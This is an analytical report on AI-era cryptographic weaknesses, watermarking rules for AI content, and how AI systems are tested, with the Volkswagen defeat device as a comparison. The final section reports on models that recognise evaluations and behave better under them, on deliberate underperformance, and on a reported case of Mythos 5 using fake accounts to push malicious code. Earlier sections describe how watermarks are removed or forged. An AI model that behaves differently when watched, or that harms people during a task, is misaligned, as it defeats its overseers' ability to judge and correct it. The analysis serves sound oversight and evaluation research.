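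Bellovin recalls that in 2005 the NSA urged everyone to move from RSA to elliptic curves. If Valsorda is right, a company that took this advice and chose a 256-bit curve would now need to migrate sooner than one that kept a long RSA key.

Such a weakness would also be harder to contain than SHA-1's. A forger who can calculate a private key from a public one does not need the victim to sign anything, so it is not enough for honest signers to switch algorithms. As Valsorda explains, a system is safe only once it no longer trusts any vulnerable key. A phone that accepts both old and new signatures would still accept a forged update signed with the old algorithm.

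The agencies' reassurance is compatible with this. An attack that costs millions of dollars per key could threaten a few valuable targets at once without being widespread. Such an attack would fit Whitehouse's remark that exploitation would remain "the domain of national security". But attacks usually get cheaper, as those on SHA-1 did.

### The dispute over secrecy

NIST is responsible for the civilian standards, so many people looked to it for an explanation. In its statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster, starting with critical systems. It also said it would soon publish a timetable with earlier dates for retiring the algorithms that quantum computers threaten. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that NIST named no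 algorithms and that its assurance appears to cover only the published lattice papers.

Soghoian complains more broadly that people who know the details have promised to keep quiet, which leaves everyone else to act on hints. The hints conflict. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company that the government had briefed, advised assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Valsorda thinks RSA may be fine for now. Schneier said a reliable source told him that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken, though in the cryptographers' sense. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said that people were reading too much into the advisories. An engineer choosing between longer RSA keys and a rushed move to ML-DSA gets a different answer from each of them.

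The confusion did harm. Rumours that an AI laboratory had cracked RSA-2048 were already circulating before the announcements, and Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing the claim, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). Cryptocurrency prices then plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a US official eventually had to explain that "people don't need to hoard food". Soghoian also worries that organisations will upgrade in a panic and take down important systems. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advised ordinary users simply to keep their software up to date.

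The case for keeping the method secret is strong, because criminals and foreign agencies could use a published attack at once, while defenders need months or years to replace an algorithm. The case for hiding the algorithm's name is weaker. Naming it would show rival researchers where to look, and knowing that an attack exists helps them find one. But Valsorda published a plausible guess within hours of the advisory, so serious adversaries have probably made the same guess. Those who still lack the information are mostly organisations without a cryptographer to read the NSA's lists.

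The secrecy also makes it hard to judge the claims, some of which are much easier to check than others.

| Claim | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Two files share a SHA-1 digest | Everything: anyone can calculate both digests |
| RSA-896 has been factored | Everything: anyone can multiply the factors |
| Anthropic's lattice algorithm works | The published papers and machine-checked proofs |
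| Anthropic's algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA | Its cost against those standards, but not whether someone will improve it |
| AI companies found weaknesses in algorithms now in use | Only that two companies and two governments agree |
| The weaknesses affect 256-bit elliptic curves | The NSA's lists, but not the weaknesses |

The agreement between companies and governments is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, since Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors and neither gains much from inventing a flaw. It is weaker evidence of how serious the weaknesses are. The companies could solve a public challenge to demonstrate an attack without explaining how it works, as Weis did with RSA-896, but only if the attack takes little enough computation to run.

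Future findings may be even harder to check. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the laboratories' AI research on cryptography. The agency had also proposed that any further work should require security clearances and give it a "first look" at the results. The day before the report, Anthropic and OpenAI had argued that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If only the NSA can see which attacks have failed, nobody else can use those failures as a reason to trust an algorithm.

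## Marks that identify AI-generated content

A valid digital signature on a photograph shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures can't identify the many AI-generated pictures that were never signed or whose signatures were removed, so AI companies also hide marks in the content itself. Google, for example, embeds a watermark called SynthID in the output of its commercial AI products. EU law now requires machine-readable marks on most AI-generated content.

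### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually has several suitable candidates and picks one at random, with better candidates more likely to be picked. A watermark makes that choice slightly less random. In a simplified version of Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, the software combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to label half of the vocabulary "favoured". The labels look random and change at every position. The model draws two candidates in the usual way, and if only one is favoured, it writes that one.

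Readers see ordinary text, but anyone with the key can work out the labels again and count the favoured tokens. Unmarked text contains about half. If $k$ of $n$ tokens are favoured, the z-score measures how surprising that would be in unmarked text:

$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

Suppose 120 of 200 tokens are favoured, a share of 60%, when chance alone would give 100. The z-score is the excess of 20 divided by the standard deviation of 7.07, or 2.83. About one in 400 unmarked texts would score that high. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same share gives a z-score of 6.32, which fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would reach.

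Editing weakens the signal quickly, because each token's label depends on that token and the four before it. If an editor replaces one token in ten at random, only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of positions keep their signal, and the share of favoured tokens falls from 60% to about 56%.

| Length in tokens | z-score, unedited | z-score after replacing one token in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
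| 4,000 | 12.6 | 7.5 |

A detector set to wrongly flag one unmarked text in 100 flags only texts with a z-score of at least 2.33, so it would usually miss the short text after editing. It would also flag about 10,000 of every million texts that people wrote themselves.

The signal also depends on how much choice the model has. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the expected share of favoured tokens for the simplest version as

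$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1 - C}{4}$$

where $C$ is the chance that both draws produce the same token. With two equally likely candidates, $C$ is one half and the share is 62.5%. If only one token fits, $C$ is 1 and there is no signal at all. This is why, as Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, explain, computer code usually carries a weaker mark than a story. Pictures and sound are easier to mark than text because they offer far more detail to vary.

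The mark does not seem to make the text noticeably worse. Delbianco and colleagues report that Google compared user feedback on about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant decline. Companies may still have commercial reasons to avoid it. Fábrega and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI left watermarks out of ChatGPT in 2024 partly because it feared people would use the product less.

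### Metadata, fingerprints and logs

Provenance metadata is a signed statement attached to a file. The best-known format is Content Credentials, from a coalition of media and technology companies called C2PA. The signature makes the statement much more certain than a z-score, but anyone can strip the statement from the file, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. Susser and colleagues point out that a signature should break if someone alters the file, while an AI watermark should survive the alteration.

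A provider can also keep records of what its system has produced. With fingerprinting, it stores a short description of each output and later looks for files that nearly match. With logging, it stores the output itself. Users cannot remove these records because only the provider holds them, but keeping data about everything customers make is expensive and bad for customers' privacy.

| Technique | How a true result is lost | How a false result can arise |
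|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Someone edits or regenerates the content | Someone copies the mark onto other content |
| Signed metadata | Someone strips it or takes a screenshot | A trusted device signs a false file |
| Fingerprint | The file changes too much to match | An unrelated file resembles a stored one |
| Log | The provider deletes the record | A person independently writes the same short text |

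None of these techniques helps with a model that someone runs on their own computer with the marking turned off. A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that a person made the content.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. It names no technique, but the methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The article has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and a July amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. That grace period has ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), and providers that do not comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

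The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out the techniques. The code is voluntary, and independent experts wrote it for the Commission. It states that in most cases no single technique meets all four of the law's requirements, so providers who sign it must normally use two layers: signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.

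Free-form text, such as a reply in a chat window, needs only the watermark because it has nowhere to carry metadata. Text of 200 tokens or fewer needs no mark. Text inside a PDF or Word file can carry metadata, so it needs both layers. A single layer is also enough for certain physical products, mainly instructive ones, that prevent their output from leaving the device. Fingerprinting and logging are optional and are not enough on their own. Signatories must also offer a detector, usually free of charge, and test their marks against ordinary changes, such as compression and translation, and against deliberate attacks. But the Code sets no maximum error rate, and providers choose which attacks to consider.

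Using both metadata and a watermark protects well against accidental loss. If 60% of uploads lose their metadata and 5% lose their watermark, only 3% lose both, assuming the losses are independent. The combination adds much less protection against someone who wants to hide a picture's origin, because they can discard the metadata with a screenshot. Nearly all the protection then comes from the watermark.

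On 8 July the Commission found the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, reached the same conclusion a day later. This gives signatories less protection than harmonised standards, which carry a presumption of conformity. According to Delbianco and colleagues, following the Code creates no such presumption and is not conclusive evidence of compliance. An authority can still investigate a signatory and find its watermark inadequate.

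Signing nevertheless has practical advantages. The law firm Reed Smith notes that authorities may count adherence as a mitigating factor when they set fines, and that companies that do not sign may face more requests for information. According to the European Commission, those companies must also prove that their own methods are adequate, and different national authorities will assess them individually. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission list of signatories). In August, Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

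### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Its starting date is also 2 August 2026. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that names the provider and the system and gives the time of creation. The disclosure must be extremely hard to remove, as far as technically feasible, and consistent with widely accepted industry standards. Providers must also offer a free detection tool. The act names no standard or edition, so it avoids the static references that tie American prescription rules to old documents.

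China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, are more specific. Providers must add a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A mandatory national standard sets the format. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Online platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and tell users when they find it. If the metadata is missing but there are other signs of AI, the platform labels the content as suspected AI output.

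| | Names a technique? | Covers text? | Hidden mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | No | Yes | Any that meets the four requirements |
| EU, Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, if longer than 200 tokens | Signed metadata and a watermark, with exceptions |
| California | No | No | Any that is very hard to remove |
| China | Yes | Yes | Metadata, with watermarks encouraged |

The mark that China requires is thus the easiest to remove. Its rules partly compensate by forbidding people to remove or forge labels maliciously and by requiring platforms to look for other evidence. A fixed format also helps, because every platform knows where to look. A European platform checking for a watermark may have to try each provider's detector in turn, at least until 2 February 2027, the Code's deadline for making detectors work together.

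### Removing watermarks from images

Older image watermarks were built to survive compression, cropping and even printing. AI image editors pose a different threat because they can redraw a picture instead of just altering it. The redrawn picture looks the same to a person but may not contain the watermark.

*UnMarker*, a 2025 paper by Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo, describes an attack that requires no access to the detector or knowledge of how the watermark works. The researchers tested it on several types of watermark, including "semantic" ones, which change the picture's structure and are harder to remove. The best detection rate among these fell to 43%, so a platform using that detector would miss more than half of the attacked images.

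Later that year, *Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (Fu, Carter and colleagues, 2025) tested five published watermarks against diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. It reports that the attacks often cut the decoding rate to between 0% and 5%, with little visible change to the picture. *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (Ni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found near-zero recovery for three of the same watermarks. The two papers come from one university and share two authors, so they do not independently confirm each other. But the first paper cites earlier work by another team in which detection of several watermarks fell from nearly 100% to about chance.

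A watermark can still be detectable when its decoding rate is low. These watermarks carry a message in bits, and random guessing gets half of them right, so a rate below 5% presumably counts whole messages. Suppose an attack damages 10 bits of a 100-bit message. The decoder may fail to read the message, but 90 matching bits out of 100 give a z-score of 8 relative to random guessing. A detector that only checked whether the provider's known mark was present would still find it easily. The law requires that check, so the 0–5% figures may overstate the damage.

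Both papers also include a proof that diffusion can erase a watermark completely. The proof applies only in the limit where the added noise leaves nothing of the original picture. An attacker wants to remove the watermark but keep the picture, and the proof does not show that this is always possible. The experiments are better evidence that it often is.

The stronger attack in each paper uses the watermark's own decoder as a guide. This creates a problem for the Code, which requires signatories to give the public a way to check content, either through an online service or by publishing software. Published software would give attackers the decoder, whereas an online service gives them only the results of each check. The provider can also limit how many checks each person runs, which the Code encourages. But the Code guarantees free, unrestricted access to regulators, journalists and researchers,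 so the provider has to make sure that attackers cannot pose as one of them.

None of the five watermarks was SynthID, so the percentages do not apply to Google's products. The results do show that a watermark that survives compression and cropping may not survive an AI editor. A propagandist with one important fake would find the extra work of removing a mark trivial. Most people who post AI pictures have no reason to remove the mark, so it will probably stay in place.

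### Can any watermark be strong enough?

A better watermark might resist all these attacks. *Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2024 paper by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, argues that a truly strong one is impossible. By "strong" they mean that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove the mark without making the content noticeably worse. The argument has four premises:

1. The attacker can tell whether a changed version is still good.
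2. The attacker can make random small changes that fairly often leave the quality intact.
3. Enough of these changes, keeping only the good versions, lead to something close to a random choice from all good versions.
4. The detector rarely flags a random good version.

If all four hold, the attacker can keep making changes until almost nothing connects the result to the marked original. Suppose the detector flags one in 100 of all good essays on a topic. An attacker who starts with a marked essay and moves at random among the good ones for long enough has about a 1% chance of ending on a flagged one. The attacker needs neither the key nor the detector. The researchers also used a practical version of this attack to remove several text and image watermarks with only a small loss of quality.

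The first premise usually holds for a product review or a holiday picture. It holds less often for a long proof, where one wrong symbol can ruin the result and the attacker may not notice. But judging an answer is generally easier than writing one, and AI models have become much better at both. An attacker whose own unmarked model can write equally good essays doesn't need to remove a mark. The argument matters most for an attacker who wants a marked model's quality but has only weaker tools for editing.

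Paraphrasing software and image editors already make the kind of changes the second premise requires. The third premise is the hardest to confirm. Small changes to a novel might replace every sentence without altering the plot, so a mark hidden in the plot could survive. Some tasks have few good answers, which gives an attacker few alternatives to move to but also leaves little room for a watermark.

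A designer can't easily give up the fourth premise, because a detector that flagged a large share of good essays would lead to false accusations against many people who wrote their own.

So the premises seem to hold roughly for most pictures and ordinary prose. But the theorem does not imply that removal is easy. An attacker might need hundreds of changes and quality checks for each item, which a spammer might not find worthwhile. A watermark that is not strong can therefore still be useful against adversaries who would gain little from removing it.

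Delbianco and colleagues describe another limit, which applies even without an attacker. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between marked and unmarked text, a measure that runs from 0 if the two are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. The chance that a detector gives a random marked text a higher score than a random unmarked one is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + d - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

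If heavy editing reduces $d$ to 0.2, no detector can exceed 68%, and a coin toss would achieve 50%.

### Smaller claims that an auditor can check

In October 2026 Delbianco and colleagues replied to the impossibility argument by asking whether the law needs a strong watermark. They did not dispute the theorem. Article 50(2) requires robustness only as far as it is feasible. They propose that each provider publish a certificate stating which texts its detector handles, how much editing it tolerates and how often it makes each kind of mistake. An auditor could then try to prove the certificate wrong.

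The proposed detector would return "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". The provider first runs it on marked and unmarked texts of known origin and sets a separate limit for each type of error. It might allow a 1% rate of finding a watermark in unmarked text and a 10% rate of ruling one out in marked text, since a false accusation usually does more harm than a missed watermark. The result is inconclusive when a text's score is typical of both groups or of neither.

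A test of the idea used simulated text with a simple watermark. After random replacement of 10% of the tokens, the detector recognised 23.9% of marked texts at a length of 200 tokens and 89.9% at 3,200. About two thirds of the 200-token texts were inconclusive. The Code's duty to mark therefore begins at a length where light editing often makes the result inconclusive. The predictability of the text also mattered. Two groups of texts both had 1,600 usable tokens and 15% replaced, but the inconclusive rate was 4.9% in the first group and 51.9% in the second, which was more predictable.

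The simulation also showed that a provider could easily overestimate how much editing a mark can survive. The detector cannot distinguish tokens that still carry the signal from those damaged by editing, so the damaged tokens dilute the rest. A provider that assumed editing simply shortens the text, leaving fewer tokens at full strength, would certify a tolerance of 36% replacement for texts with 4,000 usable tokens, when the true limit was 20%.

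The proposal's error limits hold only if the text being examined resembles the texts used to set them, and better arithmetic doesn't solve this problem. When Delbianco and colleagues set the limits on unedited text and then tested text with 15% of its tokens replaced, the detector wrongly ruled out the watermark in 80% to 99.8% of cases, instead of 10%. They propose that the provider state how much editing the certificate covers and treat anything else as inconclusive. But someone who finds a suspicious review online cannot know how much it has been edited without the original to compare it with. An adversary will also choose changes that the certificate does not cover. The certificate helps a regulator compare providers, but it is much less useful for judging a single disputed text.

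Susser and colleagues avoid disputes over single texts by using watermarks to measure how much AI content is in circulation, much as public health officials test wastewater to track a disease. Suppose a music service finds marks in 12% of new songs, and knows that its detector catches 80% of marked songs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The true share of marked songs is about $(12 - 1)/(80 - 1)$, or 14%. The service can learn this without accusing any musician. The figure would underestimate the share of AI songs if many uploaders removed the marks or used models without them. The method also doesn't meet the aim of Article 50(2), which is to let a person looking at a particular item learn its origin.

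### Forged marks

Forging a mark can do more harm than removing one. Someone who copies an AI watermark onto a genuine photograph of a crime gives the culprit a reason to call the photograph fake. Signatories to the Code commit to assessing attacks that copy or modify a mark, but making a watermark harder to remove can make it easier to misuse. Suppose an AI model writes a 1,000-token article with a strong watermark, and someone inserts the word "not" into its most important sentence. The insertion disturbs the watermark at only about five token positions, so the detector still attributes the article to the model's provider, even though the article now claims the opposite. A digital signature over the text would fail verification after the same edit.

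Signed metadata has a different weakness, because a valid signature proves that a camera signed a file but not that it captured the scene. People had taken Nikon's signatures as proof of both. In 2025 a photographer found that an ordinary feature of Nikon's Z6III camera could produce an image signed with Content Credentials from a picture that the camera had not taken with them. Nobody had broken the signature algorithm. Nikon suspended the service in September 2025 and revoked the certificates it had issued.

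Nikon could end reliance on the faulty signatures quickly because it controlled the certificates and the service was new. The revocation also affected honest photographers, whose pictures had the same kind of signature as any forgeries. A trusted timestamp would not have separated the genuine pictures from the forgeries, since the flaw was there from the start. A forged watermark is harder to deal with, because a provider can change the key for future content, but everything it has already produced still carries the old mark, as does anything a forger copies it onto.

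Using two verification methods can help expose a forgery when their results conflict. For example, a photograph with both a valid camera signature and an AI watermark warrants further examination. But the conflict alone is not enough to determine which result is wrong, and someone may have edited a real photograph with an AI tool without intending to deceive.

### Lock-in, or a defence against it?

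The Code has several features that the older rules on credit-file questions and electronic prescriptions lacked. Its two-layer requirement lasts only "so long as no single marking technique" can meet the law's demands. Signatories may switch to another technique, even a single one, if they can prove that it performs at least as well. They must test their marks regularly and correct any shortcomings. The European Commission says its AI Office, which oversees the Code, will review it at least every two years. Since Article 50(2) names no technique, replacing watermarks would not require new legislation.

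The experts also removed one likely source of lock-in. Their second draft required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video, but the final version makes it one of several ways to help detectors work together (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). A watermark that everyone can read is convenient, but attackers can also learn a good deal from it about what they need to remove or copy.

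A company with a better technique would still have to match the existing marks on all four requirements, including interoperability. Once platforms have built their software around the watermarks of 103 signatories, a new technique will work with fewer platforms than the old ones, even if it is much harder to defeat. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the company can rely on its own documented tests, but an authority may reject them. A cautious compliance officer would probably choose the two layers that the Code describes.

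Providers may settle on one metadata format for similar reasons. The Code's provider measures require established standards for metadata, and C2PA is the obvious candidate, although the measures do not name it. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, already reads the Code as encouraging a particular kind of entry in C2PA files. Settling on C2PA would be the kind of market lock-in that David and Arthur described, so repealing the Code would not undo it.

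The rule on retiring detectors makes no exception for watermarks that people have learned to forge. A signatory may replace a detector only with one that performs at least as well and still recognises content marked earlier. This is sensible if the old watermark has merely become easy to remove, because any marks that remain are still good evidence. But if people can forge the watermark, the provider needs to stop vouching for it, as Nikon did with its certificates. The provider could perhaps do this and still comply with the rule by continuing to detect the old mark while warning that it proves nothing.

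Delbianco and colleagues also point to a weak incentive to improve text detectors. Signatories may restrict public access to a detector while it remains unreliable, so a provider that dislikes public scrutiny has a reason not to improve it. The Code says these restrictions must end when better detectors become the state of the art, but the companies that would have to build those detectors are largely the ones that benefit from the restrictions.

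It is too early to call the Code a case of lock-in. Researchers have shown that a determined forger can defeat several image watermarks, but the Code does not claim that watermarks will stop everyone, and they may still label most of what ordinary users produce. On paper, the Code is better protected against lock-in than any of the earlier rules on identity checks. The greater danger is that providers and platforms will build so much around the current marks that nobody replaces them, even though the Code allows it.

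## Tests that the tested system can recognise

A car or an AI model may behave differently while someone is testing it, whereas a photograph cannot react to a watermark detector. An evaluation uses behaviour under test to predict behaviour in use, so it fails when the two differ, even if the laboratory measures everything correctly.

### The diesel emissions test

Before selling a car model in the United States or Europe, a manufacturer must show that it passes an emissions test. A driver runs the car on rollers, which work like a treadmill, and follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The basic US city schedule covers about 11 miles at an average of 21 miles an hour. The fixed schedule makes results comparable, but it also means engineers know in advance how the car will be driven during the test.

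By 2012 researchers had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted more nitrogen oxides (NOx, a group of harmful gases) on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. It therefore asked for tests of diesels sold in the US, where limits were stricter, according to a timeline by West Virginia University's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019).

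The centre tested three cars in spring 2013 with portable equipment that measured their exhaust as they drove. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes set routes in California and a journey of nearly 4,000 kilometres for one of the cars. The California Air Resources Board also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx allowed by the US standard and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed near or below the standard, so diesel technology alone could not explain the difference.

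Volkswagen began a voluntary recall in December 2014, but it did not solve the problem. Regulators demanded an explanation, and on 3 September 2015 Volkswagen engineers admitted to the California board that the cars contained a "defeat device". DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* explains that the cars had a second engine calibration intended to run only during certification testing. The software inferred that a test was under way from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers.

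The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that Volkswagen had installed the software in nearly half a million US vehicles. The oldest were from the 2009 model year, so the laboratory test had given false assurance for about six years. The researchers who exposed the problem did not need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can obtain a car and drive it.

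### Cheating and tuning to the test

A gap between laboratory and road does not prove that anyone cheated. Engineers who have to meet a limit on one schedule of speeds will naturally work hardest on those speeds. Suppose the limit is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, and a car emits 70 in the conditions that the test covers and 210 in all others. If 30% of real driving resembles the test, the car's average emissions are

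$$0.3 \times 70 + 0.7 \times 210 = 168$$

or 2.1 times the limit. No software in this car detects a test. Its makers may never have decided to pollute more on the road, and may simply have accepted every change that helped in the laboratory.

Daniel Carder, one of the researchers in the Volkswagen study, indicated the ordinary gap between road and laboratory emissions when his centre later tested other diesel vehicles. He said the centre "would not be surprised" by road emissions three to four times as high as laboratory ones, averaged over a trip (West Virginia University, 2017). Volkswagen's worst results were far outside that range, which justified suspicion but was not proof. A more direct check is to drive the laboratory's schedule of speeds on a flat road in similar weather. A car tuned to the test should emit roughly what it did on the rollers, whereas a car with a defeat device will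 emit much more because the other signs of a test are missing.

The distinction matters for deciding whom to punish, but less for deciding whether the test still works, since the air is just as dirty either way. The problem also went well beyond Volkswagen. According to research reported by the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, laboratory-certified light diesel vehicles emitted on average 2.3 times the NOx limits in real driving. The research attributed 11,400 deaths in the EU in 2015 to excess emissions from diesel vehicles of all sizes. Fining the cheats would have prevented only some of these deaths, while a better test could reduce emissions from every new car.

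Europe had started work on a better test before the scandal broke. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, and some of its data came from members of a European Commission working group that was already drafting on-road tests. New models have had to pass an on-road test since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019. The test sets broad limits on the length, speed and temperature of a trip but no exact schedule, so engineers cannot tune a car to a single set of speeds. At first it allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, so the imaginary car above would just have passed and a car like the worse Volkswagen would have failed by a wide margin. Europe also kept a laboratory test, because no two trips on public roads are identical and buyers and regulators still need comparable figures.

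### Saturation

Researchers run two main kinds of tests on AI models. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as carry out a research project unaided. Alignment tests examine what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users. Developers often use capability tests to argue that a model is safe because it could not do serious harm even if it tried.

This argument works only while the model fails some of the test. A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer shows an upper limit on their abilities. If the hardest task would take a skilled person 16 hours, a model that can do 20-hour tasks and one that can do 2,000-hour tasks may get the same score.

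METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model still misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research, but METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on its capabilities with those tasks. METR judged, partly from past trends and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic's own best task-based tests of research ability have also saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report.

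Saturation can leave an outside evaluator more dependent on the developer. When METR assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, in September, it relied primarily on background trends and on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days (METR, 2026).

New tests do not stay useful for long. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. A researcher at METR (2026) wrote in January that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, but warned that people overstate the precision of these measurements. At that rate, a test whose hardest tasks are eight times as long as today's horizon would stop being useful in about ten months.

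### Exposure

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, the model may reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen even when developers don't intend to cheat.

METR has acknowledged that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a collection it uses to measure time horizons, have public solutions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that this amounts to 64 tasks, which are almost certainly in the training data of leading models, though it is unclear how many of them METR used in its best-known benchmark. The figure measures exposure, not its effect on scores. In the worst case the effect would be large. If a model could solve 40% of unfamiliar tasks and had memorised the answers to all the exposed ones, it would score

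$$0.34 + 0.66 \times 0.40 = 0.60$$

or 60% instead of 40%.

The danger of exposure depends on what the test is for. Exposure to a hacking test can make a model look more capable than it is, so its developer may take unnecessary precautions. Memorising the approved answers to an honesty test is more dangerous, because the developer may then take too few precautions.

### Recognition

A model can also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test, for example because the scenario is too tidy or the user has no plausible reason to ask. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

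*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need, and scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated how often a random test record scored higher than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

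The researchers measured ability by asking the models directly, so the results are closer to an upper bound on what a model would detect unprompted, and they do not show whether it would act on what it detected. Models may also have answered dishonestly. But other evidence suggests that the distinction exists inside the models even when nobody asks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale for each model.

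To see why recognition matters, suppose a model misbehaves in a proportion $b$ of real tasks of some kind, recognises a proportion $r$ of tests, and always behaves well when it does. The rate of misbehaviour in testing will be

$$b(1 - r)$$

If $b$ is 1% and $r$ is 80%, then 1,000 tests will turn up about two cases instead of ten. If $r$ is 100%, even a million tests will turn up none. Volkswagen's cars were close to this extreme. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may take risks in a test that it classifies as having no real consequences.

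Anthropic has tried to measure how often recognising a test affects what its models do. Its researchers used tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic as finding this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. If awareness had suppressed misbehaviour in all 43% of transcripts, and those transcripts were otherwise typical, the true rate of misbehaviour would be about 1.75 times the measured rate, which would be a tolerable error. The error could be far larger if the model mainly recognises the tests most likely to prompt misbehaviour.

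During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software developer outside the test. Newer models behaved better, but a good score could reflect either better training or greater awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explains the improvement.

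An AI model that behaves better under test does not fit exactly into either category from the emissions case. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the test, but a model can respond to being tested without anyone writing such software. The model also does more than perform well in familiar conditions, because it can respond to the test itself. Training may produce this behaviour without the developer wanting it, if it repeatedly rewards the model in situations that look like tests, in which case an investigation that looked only for deliberate wrongdoing by an engineer would miss it.

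### Which tests the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, but does not specify particular tests. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code separate from the one on watermarks, lists types of method, such as question sets, simulations and attempts by experts to make a model misbehave, and developers who sign it choose among them. They are also expected to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose, so the Code addresses part of the recognition problem.

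California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise the assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests. The governor signed it that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

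Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would shift the choice to a regulator. Each would create a body in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

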